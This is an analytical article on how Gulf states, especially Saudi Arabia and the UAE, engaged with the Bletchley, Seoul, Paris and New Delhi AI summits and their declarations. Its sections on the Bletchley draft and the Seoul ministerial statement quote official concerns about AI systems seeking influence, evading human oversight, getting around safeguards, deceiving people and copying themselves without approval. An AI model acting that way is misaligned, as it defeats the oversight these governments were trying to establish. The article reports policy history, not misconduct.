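# Gulf states at the international AI safety summits, 2023–2026

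## The summit series and what a signature means

At the international AI summits, governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Every host has published at least one political text with a list of the governments that agreed to it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are on the Bletchley list and the list for the Seoul ministers' text. The UAE is on some versions of the Paris list, and Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman are on the New Delhi list. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are on none of these lists.

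Those six countries are the Gulf states, the members of a regional bloc, the Gulf Cooperation Council. The Bletchley list has an entry for the European Union but none for the Gulf bloc, so one has to look at each Gulf government separately. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government body for AI, usually speaks for Saudi Arabia on AI, and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, usually speaks for the UAE. Two Abu Dhabi organisations also take part in their own right: G42, an AI company, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute that develops the Falcon models.

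### From safety to impact

| Date | Official name | Host | Main government texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea (Seoul) | Separate texts from a leaders' session and a ministers' session |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
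| 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India (New Delhi) | New Delhi Declaration |

The British hosts wanted a narrow agenda. They focused on two kinds of risk in their public introduction, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). These were misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies, which they thought were better placed. Four of their five objectives concerned the safety of the most capable models, and the fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

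Seoul kept the safety agenda and widened it. Ministers there issued a statement "for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity", and several countries committed to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The summit's official name had already dropped the word "safety" at Seoul, and France added "action" for the Paris summit. Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. The organisers focused on innovation and economic opportunity, along with a broader set of risks that included AI's energy use and its effect on jobs. Severe risks remained on the programme, with a planned discussion of the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the UK had commissioned after Bletchley.

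By the New Delhi summit, the vocabulary had moved further. The Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* describes the vision Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented as "ethical, inclusive AI". *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, describes the purpose of the series as the safe, reliable and ethical use of AI, inclusive growth and digital transformation, and does not mention misuse or loss of control. This Emirati description of the summits is no substitute for India's own, but it is arguably more useful for a study of Gulf positions.

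The series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). WAM calls the UAE a co-chair of the Geneva summit, while Swiss President Guy Parmelin, quoted in the Hindustan Times, called the country a partner. The UAE will host the following summit, in 2028. If it follows earlier hosts' practice, it will write the first draft of a summit text.

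### How a declaration comes about

A summit declaration is a non-binding political text that the host publishes in the name of the governments that agree to it. The host writes a draft and sends it to the invited governments, which comment in private. The host then settles the wording and publishes the text with a list of names. Reporters saw a draft of the Bletchley declaration, which gives a rare look at the middle of this process. Later hosts may have handled some steps differently.

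The draft was dated 16 October 2023. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that the UK had circulated it to attendees and wanted to finish the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's advisers had also travelled to China, the EU and the United States to agree on a text, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, which drew on Guardian reporting. So the hosts meant to do most of the negotiating privately, before the ministers met.

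The quotations from the draft overlap enough with the final text, which the UK published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), to show what changed in those two weeks. The draft described AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final version refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is much vaguer and no longer describes AI systems as seeking anything. The final version also has "most significant capabilities" where the draft had "most dangerous capabilities", and developers of "potentially harmful" systems where the draft had "potentially dangerous" ones, but both versions use the word "catastrophic".

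The two versions don't show who wanted the softer wording. It could have been a government that doubted the idea of AI systems out of control, one that found the phrasing unscientific, or the British drafters on a second reading. The leaked papers do show that the European Commission pushed for a process of international collaboration on frontier safety and wanted the agreed approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation, including its attention to cyber misuse and loss of control. Milligan and Deutsch don't report any Gulf government arguing for or against such proposals.

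The Bletchley declaration has no legal force. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford, suggests that "summit" may have been the wrong word for the event, because it makes Europeans think of leaders arguing until four in the morning over a binding agreement, which Bletchley was never going to produce. The drafters also left room for national discretion. The text uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, and the governments recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances, so a government that signed took on very little that anyone could later hold it to.

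On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group produced a more demanding text. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a meeting between AI companies and leaders from ten countries and the EU on how governments and developers should work together on testing. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) shows that the same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session at Seoul six months later. No Gulf state was in either group, but absence alone does not show that a state refused to take part, since it could only decline if it was invited.

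### Who is on a list, and why

The Bletchley Declaration has no signatures. It ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union under the heading "The countries represented were". The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that the countries attending had agreed to the declaration. The hosts treated attendance and agreement as more or less the same thing. News outlets reported that the countries had "signed" the declaration, and the word has remained in use.

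Even so, the countries listed under the declaration differ from the expected guests. On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit, the hosts updated their page of confirmed attendees, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which shares its short title with the introduction. It lists 27 governments besides the UK's, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and New Zealand, but not Chile. The declaration's list of countries represented includes Chile but not New Zealand. It did so from the start, as shown by a copy that LUMSA, a university in Rome, posted on 2 November 2023.

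Although the two lists alone could suggest that New Zealand attended the Bletchley summit and declined to sign, nobody represented the country there, and RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) gives that as the reason it did not sign. Three days before the summit its officials still expected to go, according to RNZ's *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023), but they had not settled the level of representation because the country had a caretaker government. New Zealand signed the Seoul ministers' statement in May 2024 and joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024. Inside Government's *NZ to join UK Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* quotes the responsible minister, Judith Collins, calling the declaration "an important international agreement". The current version of the British page, updated on 13 February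 2025, records New Zealand's later addition on a separate line below the original list. Chile presumably confirmed late.

A government can be a party to a text from a summit it never attended, and its name on a list of confirmed guests does not prove that anyone turned up. A government can also attend without signing, as the United States did in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance gave a speech.

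The British hosts of the Bletchley summit said beforehand that they would bring together about 100 participants, including "a small number of countries" that had already done some thinking on frontier AI. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar are not on the list of confirmed attendees and may not have been invited. Their absence from the Bletchley Declaration therefore reflects the guest list and is not evidence of their views on catastrophic risk.

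### What counts as frontier-risk language

Frontier AI, as the UK Government defined it, means AI models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. Frontier-risk language is wording that names severe or catastrophic harm from these models, for example help with biological weapons or the loss of human control.

A sentence must meet both halves of that definition to count as frontier-risk language. A sentence about biased hiring software describes a real harm, but it concerns neither the most capable models nor a catastrophe. A sentence that calls for AI to be "safe, trustworthy and responsible" names no harm and could appear in almost any government document on any technology. By this standard, WAM's phrase about safe, reliable and ethical use is not frontier-risk language, but the Bletchley sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm"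 is. Disinformation is harder to classify. The Bletchley text mentions it as a risk that frontier systems may amplify, in the same sentence as its concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but a mention of disinformation without severe harm falls outside the definition.

Frontier-risk language also varies in strength. It is stronger in the October draft than in the final Bletchley text, and a yes-or-no count across four summits would not show this change.

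### Evidence of backing and of resistance

A delegation backs frontier-risk language when it does more than courtesy requires. The clearest example is a speech in which a minister names loss of control or biological misuse as a reason to act. Proposing wording is even stronger evidence, because it takes effort and other governments can object to it. The European Commission's requests before Bletchley are an example. Follow-up work also counts, and it counts for more the more resources it requires. A national institute that tests advanced models needs staff, money and access to the models. Nominating an expert to an international panel takes much less, and under the British plan that Milligan and Deutsch describe, every country at Bletchley would nominate one, so a nomination hardly distinguishes one country from another.

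Evidence of resistance would be an objection on the record, a formal reservation (a statement that a government accepts a text except for some passage), or a report that a named delegation had asked for a deletion. The softening of the Bletchley draft is documented, but it is not known who was responsible, so it is not evidence against any particular government. A refusal to sign is informative when the government explains it. The UK, for example, said it declined to sign the Paris statement because the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security, which is the opposite of resisting safety language.

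According to the UK Government's record of the discussions at Bletchley, some participants wanted governments to be able to presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and one suggestion was that governments should test models early in training. Others stressed present-day harms or access to computing power. Any of these points would be clear evidence of a Saudi or Emirati position if we knew that a minister from either country had made it. The hosts referred throughout to "participants", "many participants" and "several attendees", and did not attribute the suggestions to particular delegations.

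A signature is weak evidence for or against a government's support. It is evidence of support only to the extent that supporters are more likely to sign than indifferent governments. According to the hosts, the countries attending Bletchley agreed to the text, so supporters and indifferent governments were both almost certain to sign, and a signature should barely change an observer's opinion. Signatories also accept the whole text. Besides catastrophic harm, the Bletchley Declaration covers development, public services and the digital divide, and a government may have signed because of those topics.

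A signature is fair evidence that a government found the text tolerable, since it could have stayed away or, like the United States and the UK in Paris, refused to sign.

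## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the summit. The declaration has ten paragraphs and first mentions frontier AI in the fourth. The UK Government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), lists nine of the endorsing countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The British hosts presumably wanted to publicise support from outside the few countries that build the most advanced models.

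### The passages on frontier AI

The declaration's fourth paragraph starts by defining frontier AI to include both the most capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI", meaning systems for one kind of task that could still cause harm. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs six days after it ended that the meaning of frontier AI had been a contentious issue before the process started (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

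The declaration then names the two dangers on the hosts' agenda, misuse and loss of control. It attributes both partly to the models' capabilities, which "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Clifford explained the worry by pointing to rising investment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment, and nobody could say beforehand what they would be able to do.

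The signatories are "especially concerned" about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they describe no particular attack. Clifford gave the MPs the more concrete example of a terrorist who builds a bioweapon with a model's help.

The sentence about catastrophe is weaker than its vocabulary might suggest. The signatories see a "potential" for catastrophic harm but give no probability or date, and they do not mention human extinction. They call for a deeper understanding of the risks and of possible responses, which they describe as "especially urgent". A government could agree to this even if it thought the danger was remote.

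Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a roundtable on loss of control on the first day of the summit. According to the UK Government's summaries of that day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), her group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that the evidence could not rule out an existential threat from future ones. The group also raised the possibility of tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, neither of which appears in the declaration.

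The signatories place a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of frontier AI, who should test and evaluate their systems and take "other appropriate measures". They also encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no deadline for any of this, and no risk threshold at which a company would have to add safeguards or stop. An analyst at the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, observed in December 2023 that the declaration lacked specific policy goals. The governments promise to build a shared scientific picture of the risks, to support an international research network and to develop "respective risk-based policies", so each would write its own.

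Saudi Arabia gave up very little by agreeing to this, since the responsibility fell mainly on companies in other countries. The UAE had slightly more at stake, because TII was developing large models in Abu Dhabi.

### Reasons to sign for governments with other priorities

A government with no interest in catastrophic risk would still have found plenty to like in the declaration. It opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI, which the signatories want to use for health, education, food security, clean energy and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They also call fairness, privacy, transparency and a long list of other ordinary concerns "critically important". Anyone who thought the British hosts were too preoccupied with frontier AI could cite the paragraph listing those concerns.

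The signatories recognise the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that appears twice in the declaration. This wording suits both countries with no AI law and the European Union, which was then negotiating one. According to the UK Government's summary of the summit, many participants also held that national rules could work together without being uniform.

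The passages on inclusion concern the digital divide and help for developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists inclusion among the declaration's five main principles. Inclusion probably mattered more to Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda than to two wealthy Gulf states, although a wealthy state can also sign as a prospective donor or partner.

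The Bletchley Declaration refers four times to "existing international fora", which reassured governments that preferred to handle AI at the UN or in other established bodies. Saudi Arabia had a reason to care about this because it had recently gained a place on the UN's advisory body on AI. The Saudi press mentioned that place with some pride in its coverage of Bletchley.

The declaration's wording was at least partly broad by design. When Clifford explained to the MPs how Britain, the United States and China had found common ground, he said that the hosts "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". The need to include China is therefore a documented reason for the general wording, but no comparable account exists for the Gulf states.

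### The Saudi delegation

Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of SDAIA, represented Saudi Arabia. He joined two discussions on the first day, according to Leaders MENA's *Saudi Arabian Official Participates in UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), a regional news report published during the summit. The subjects of these discussions match those of two of the hosts' eight roundtables almost word for word.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one session, on unpredictable leaps in the capability of frontier models. Participants concluded that developers must test new models rigorously in secure conditions, and that the potential benefits did not justify rushing. They also worried about open release, since nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities once it is freely available. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the other session, on the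 role of scientists. Her group wanted new kinds of models that are safe by design and off switches that nobody can remove, and it wanted the burden of proof to stay with the companies selling AI.

These conclusions are strong, and some go well beyond the declaration. But the UK Government again did not say who made which points, so Alghamdi could have argued for the off switches, objected to them or only listened.

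His remarks are on record only in paraphrase. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023) reports that he spoke of the need for a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the importance of collaboration. This is the most direct Saudi statement on frontier risk from the summit. It closely matches the hosts' first objective, "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI", which was the theme of one of the sessions he was due to attend that day. As reported, he named no particular harm, such as biological misuse or loss of control. The remark therefore goes slightly further than signing the declaration, but it does not meet the standard set out for frontier-risk language.

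Most of Alghamdi's speech, as reported, was about other subjects. He expected AI to change societies, economies and the whole approach to learning, and he wanted countries to focus on adapting to those changes, with room for experiment and innovation. He described a Saudi system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with up to 92% accuracy, and work on detecting breast cancer. He also mentioned Saudi Arabia's part in a World Bank partnership on digital development and a programme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women worldwide in AI skills.

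It would be unfair to read too much into that balance, because the second-day programme included a session on opportunities in health and climate, where a speaker was supposed to talk about medicine. Still, his emphasis on adaptation is suggestive. People adapt to a change that is coming anyway, whereas much of the frontier-safety agenda at Bletchley concerned what developers should do before releasing a model.

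Alghamdi also held a series of meetings on the second day. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023) follows the account of the state news agency SPA:

| Whom he met | What they discussed |
|---|---|
| Viscount Camrose, British minister for AI and intellectual property | Saudi-British cooperation on AI; the summit and the declaration |
| Gabriela Ramos, assistant director general of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | AI and the Sustainable Development Goals; UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics |
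| Alexandra van Huffelen, Dutch minister for digitalisation | How to deal with advanced AI within "a framework of international controls" |
| Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister | Cooperation on advanced technologies under Saudi Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan to diversify its economy |

The conversation with van Huffelen comes closest to regulation, but "international controls" could mean anything from a treaty to a set of ethical guidelines, and the stated aim was to secure the benefits of AI for humanity. SPA's report of the meeting with Teo mentions only economic cooperation, although Teo had chaired the roundtable on loss of control the day before. Such reports are short and diplomatic, and the meeting may well have covered more.

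A second Saudi Gazette article, *SDAIA president engages with global digital leaders at UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), adds a meeting with Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and describes SDAIA as an advocate of "a standardized international approach to ethical AI governance". If that describes Saudi policy accurately, the Saudis wanted more uniformity than the declaration offers, since it refers twice to national circumstances. However, the standard would concern ethics, and even an elaborate international standard on AI ethics could omit biological weapons.

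### The Emirati delegation

Much less is on record about the Emiratis. *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* (Duncan, 2023), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, includes photographs of Omar Al Olama at Bletchley Park, one of them with Donelan. The photographs are better evidence of attendance than the article's list of governments, which includes New Zealand, apparently by mistake. As minister for AI, Al Olama presumably led the delegation, but the article does not quote him.

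His role in the roundtables is equally unclear. Nobody from a Gulf state chaired any of the eight on the first day. British ministers chaired all three on the second, according to the UK Government's summaries of that day, also published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Clifford said that ministers from all 28 countries were invited to the second day's ministerial discussions, so Al Olama could have spoken there.

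Al Olama had given his opinions three weeks before the summit, at a conference in Dubai on 11 October. *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (Cabral, 2023) reported him as saying that governments had to address the challenges of AI now to prevent a "big catastrophe", and that waiting 20 years would be too late. He thought that people who were ahead of the industry and the regulators had the means to cause widespread damage. He gave military drones as an example of something that could go wrong.

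The minister's remarks are much more alarmed than anything in the reports of Alghamdi's speech. They overlap with the declaration on misuse, although a drone that goes wrong is a different problem from a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen. He made them at home before the summit, so they show what he was willing to say in public, which may differ from what his delegation argued for in Britain.

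In the same speech, Al Olama said, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible," explaining that a self-driving car needs very different rules from a language model. He wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI, sector by sector. The declaration allows for this, since each country may classify risks in its own way. Its passage on frontier developers is harder to reconcile with his view, because a general-purpose model has no single use, and early testing is meant to find dangerous capabilities before anyone has decided what to use the model for. Al Olama did not say whether he saw a conflict, and a government could consistently regulate uses by sector while also supporting early testing.

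TII attended separately from the government's delegation. It made its own safety promises at the Seoul summit the following May, when Emirati developers joined a pledge by leading AI companies, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024).

### The session on testing models before release

On 2 November the summit split into two tracks. Donelan chaired the track for ministers from all the countries, who agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI. Sunak chaired the leaders' meeting with AI companies on safety testing, in which no Gulf state took part.

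The governments in Sunak's session were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the UK and the EU. The UK Government's statement of the outcome also lists the companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, but not TII.

The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested before and after release, above all for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated the models developed in its country. Sunak argued that until then only the developers had tested their models, and that governments "shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", as quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Clifford gave the MPs two further reasons. Companies do not know enough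 about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them, and competition would discourage a repeat of the six months that OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4. Like the declaration, the agreement was not binding, and governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances".

Clifford said the hosts had always planned this session for "like-minded" countries, with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation". He called the format "G7-plus-plus", after the group of seven large advanced economies. He was answering a question about China and did not explain how the hosts had treated other countries. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both have long-standing security ties with Britain and the United States, so that criterion alone would not have excluded them. Israel and Switzerland were also absent. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the declaration, 18 had no seat of their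 own in the session. There is no report that a Gulf government asked to join or turned down an invitation.

The arrangement still affected the Gulf states, because they would be using the models. The participants planned to share test results, when it was safe, with other countries where a company would deploy its model, and to bring more countries into the work later. A Gulf government could hope to receive some of the findings, but it had no say in the choice of tests, at least at this stage.

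### Did either state shape the wording?

There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia or the UAE shaped the declaration or resisted its frontier-risk language, though both had time to try. British representatives began discussions with other countries in September 2023, according to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), weeks before the draft that reporters saw.

Saudi and British officials also met separately that month at a roundtable on AI in Riyadh, which the British Embassy helped to organise. The British ambassador attended, as did Yaser Al-Onaizan, a senior official at Saudi Arabia's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia-UK roundtable on AI tackles ethics, regulations* lists the subjects as regulation and ethics, including privacy, public trust and transparency. The declaration's paragraph on ordinary risks also mentions privacy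 and transparency, but so does nearly every text on AI ethics, so the overlap doesn't show a connection between the roundtable and the declaration.

The UK Government's summary of the summit is slightly more informative because it names some participants. It lists initiatives raised by South Korea, China and the African Union, and it names the domestic AI frameworks of the UK, the EU, the United States and China. Neither list includes a Saudi or Emirati proposal. The hosts gave examples and did not claim the lists were complete, so the omission only slightly lowers the odds that a Gulf delegation put forward something substantial.

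When the committee's chair asked Clifford which points had been hardest to agree on, he declined to discuss the negotiations or individual contributions. He named open-source models as one of the big unanswered questions and said the issue had come up in the communiqué as well as the roundtables. Yet the declaration doesn't mention open-source models. The UAE had an obvious interest in that omission, since TII releases Falcon models for anyone to download. France had a similar interest because of Mistral, and Meta was also at the summit. The UAE's interest is a reason to look for lobbying, but so far nobody has documented any.

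The British press release still uses the draft's phrase "potentially dangerous", which was softened to "potentially harmful" in the final text. The British may have preferred the stronger word and given it up at another government's request, or a press officer may have been working from an old version. If there was a request, it could have come from any of 27 other governments or the EU.

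## The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024

Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. It describes the dangers of frontier AI in much more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. In the available accounts, neither delegation repeated the statement's strongest passages in public.

### Two sessions and three texts

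The Seoul summit produced three easily confused government texts in two days. According to the Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*, leaders met by video for an hour and a half on the evening of 21 May, and ministers met in person the next afternoon at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. The leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety, and the ministers agreed to a separate Ministerial Statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) distinguishes the three texts, although its title could mislead readers about who signed the declaration. Only ten countries and the European Union signed it, while 27 countries and the EU signed the statement.

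No Gulf state took part in the leaders' session, which was by invitation. The Korean presidential office briefed reporters the day before, and Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, listed the G7, Singapore and Australia as the countries invited. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms that Wong joined at the invitation of the South Korean president and the British prime minister. Together with South Korea, these are the ten countries in the declaration, so apparently every invited government accepted. There is no sign that the hosts invited any Gulf government, so the absence of Saudi Arabia and the UAE does not appear to have been a refusal.

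The Gulf states were not party to the leaders' declaration, but they missed less on frontier risk than one might expect. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) mentions a "broad range of risks from AI" and the particular responsibility of frontier developers, but it names no severe harm, so it does not count as frontier-risk language by the standard applied to the Bletchley text. It also calls for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase missing from the ministers' text. That phrase might have been awkward for the Gulf monarchies, though nobody has given that as a reason for the guest list.

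The annex, published by the UK Government, matters more. In it, the leaders proposed to share information about models' capabilities and limitations, exchange tests and monitor safety incidents. They also wanted a network of institutes "among key partners". The annex did not promise Gulf governments outside that group a part in the exchange.

### What the ministers agreed to

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with "We, the Ministers of" and a list of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so "we" includes both countries throughout. Six of its paragraphs concern safety.

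The ministers begin with "the full spectrum of AI risks" and a list of familiar principles such as transparency and privacy. In the second paragraph, they recognise that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed there that could pose severe risks.

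At Bletchley, only the smaller group in Sunak's session had agreed to have outsiders evaluate the models developed in their countries. In Seoul, Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted a weaker version, recognising a role in promoting evaluations but not in ensuring that they happen. This had some practical meaning for the UAE, where TII develops the Falcon models. The frameworks would also apply to "commercially or publicly available" models, which arguably include those that anyone can download, such as Falcon. But the ministers did not say which models count as frontier AI, so the UAE could have argued that Falcon did not.

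In the third paragraph, the ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. They connect this to the treaties that ban these weapons and to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. This probably made the passage easy to accept, because every government present already had a duty to prevent that danger and the ministers were only recognising a new way it could arise.

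The fourth paragraph, which is not based on any treaty, covers loss of control. The severe risk here is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers give the examples of a model getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. They want more empirical data on systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", which can carry out long tasks on their own. They also acknowledge the need to prevent misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

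This paragraph of the statement contains the clearest language on frontier risk that Gulf governments had signed by then. It is also the hardest to explain as routine diplomacy, because in 2024 many people still regarded the idea of AI escaping human control as science fiction.

### The plan for risk thresholds

The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia on thresholds for severe risk. Governments and their partners would first define the capabilities that could be dangerous, such as real help with a biological weapon, and then identify the level at which the risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Because the threshold refers to risk without safeguards, a model above it could still be acceptable if its safeguards were good enough.

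The statement leaves out most of what would make a threshold effective. The ministers do not say who would measure a model against it, what should happen to a model that crosses it, or whether a developer would ever have to stop. They set themselves only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE, along with 25 other countries and the EU, agreed to help look for the thresholds at which AI risks become severe. Descriptions at the time tended to make the plan sound bolder. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* quotes Michelle Donelan, who co-chaired the session, saying that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the governments as setting "red lines".

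### Is the wording more specific than Bletchley's?

Yes, at least about the dangers. The passages on biology show this best.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Field or weapon | Biotechnology | Chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery |
| Who might use the model | Not specified | Non-state actors |
| What they might do with its help | Not specified | Develop, produce, acquire or use such weapons |
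| Basis for judging the risk | Not specified | The model's capabilities in context, without mitigations |
| Degree of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe" |

An official in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could use the Seoul text to design a test of whether a model, with its safeguards switched off, gives a small group substantial help in making or obtaining a biological weapon. The Bletchley Declaration offers only a field of science and a general worry about misuse, so a test based on it could cover almost anything. People would still argue about whether a given result on the Seoul test counts as "meaningfully" assisting.

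The wording on loss of control changed just as much. Before the Bletchley summit, the British had dropped their draft's description of AI systems that seek influence. Seven months later, ministers accepted that a model might have a *propensity* to evade oversight, an idea close to the one the British had removed. The countries that objected in October may have disliked the earlier phrasing but accepted the technical term, or they may have changed their minds or not endorsed the Seoul statement. China and Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and are missing from the Seoul statement, but there is no evidence that either had asked for the softer wording.

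The Seoul statement is weaker than the Bletchley Declaration in a few respects. It drops the word "catastrophic", which Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024) highlighted in recalling Bletchley. The ministers use "severe" eight times without defining it. Their examples of severe risk include neither cybersecurity, one of the two fields of special concern at Bletchley, nor a state using AI to build its own weapons.

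Before the summit, a senior Korean official told reporters to expect "noticeable progress" in defining the risks. Nam explained that the Bletchley signatories had not identified them in detail because discussions were at an early stage and countries had different views. Computer Weekly wrote that the Seoul statement still "lacked specificity". That criticism is fair of the governments' commitments, but the statement was specific about the dangers.

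### What the other half offered

The statement has seven paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity and six on safety. Much of a Gulf ministry's existing work could fall under innovation and inclusivity.

The ministers recognise AI's "transformative benefits" for public administration, welfare, education and healthcare, and they want citizens to have automated and accessible digital services. They single out manufacturing, logistics and finance for AI adoption, which suits oil economies that are trying to diversify. They treat investment, research and training as government responsibilities, and promise easier access to AI resources for small firms, startups and universities.

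The passages on language are especially useful to Arabic-speaking countries. The ministers want linguistic diversity in how developers design and use AI, and in the section on safety they ask for testing methods that account for different cultures and languages. A model's safeguards may work well in English and poorly in Arabic, so a Gulf government could support this request for safety as well as cultural reasons.

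South Korea made the one national contribution to the text that is on record. Its science ministry said the statement included the country's vision for low-power AI chips, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), which carried a report from the Korean agency Yonhap. No comparable claim from Saudi Arabia or the UAE has come to light, although either government would have had good reason to publicize such a contribution at home.

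Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit* (2024) shows how the statement was presented to Saudi readers. The newspaper began with cooperation on safety tests, moved on to the public sector, small firms, climate and food security, and ended with a commitment to assess "significant risks", which it did not specify. Its list of benefits closely follows the British press release, but that release also mentioned chemical and biological weapons in its first summary point. Someone evidently left them out, possibly an editor rather than the government.

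### Alghamdi in Seoul

Abdullah Alghamdi again represented Saudi Arabia, this time in person at the ministers' session. The fullest account of his speech is a paraphrase by the website Bawaba AI. He said the kingdom would use the International AI Safety Report, whose interim version had just come out, to develop policies for reducing AI's negative effects. He wanted Saudi Arabia to contribute to international safety standards and called for governments to prioritize safety assessments and "stringent protocols". He also spoke of the safety challenges of general-purpose AI and said the Global AI Summit, which SDAIA was to hold in Riyadh in September, would be a chance to coordinate safety protocols.

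This goes further than his reported remarks at Bletchley, since general-purpose AI is a broad category that includes most frontier models, and a government can carry out a safety assessment. But as far as the paraphrase shows, he named no severe harm, even though the session adopted a text about biological weapons and models that deceive their overseers. The speech therefore meets only half of the definition of frontier-risk language.

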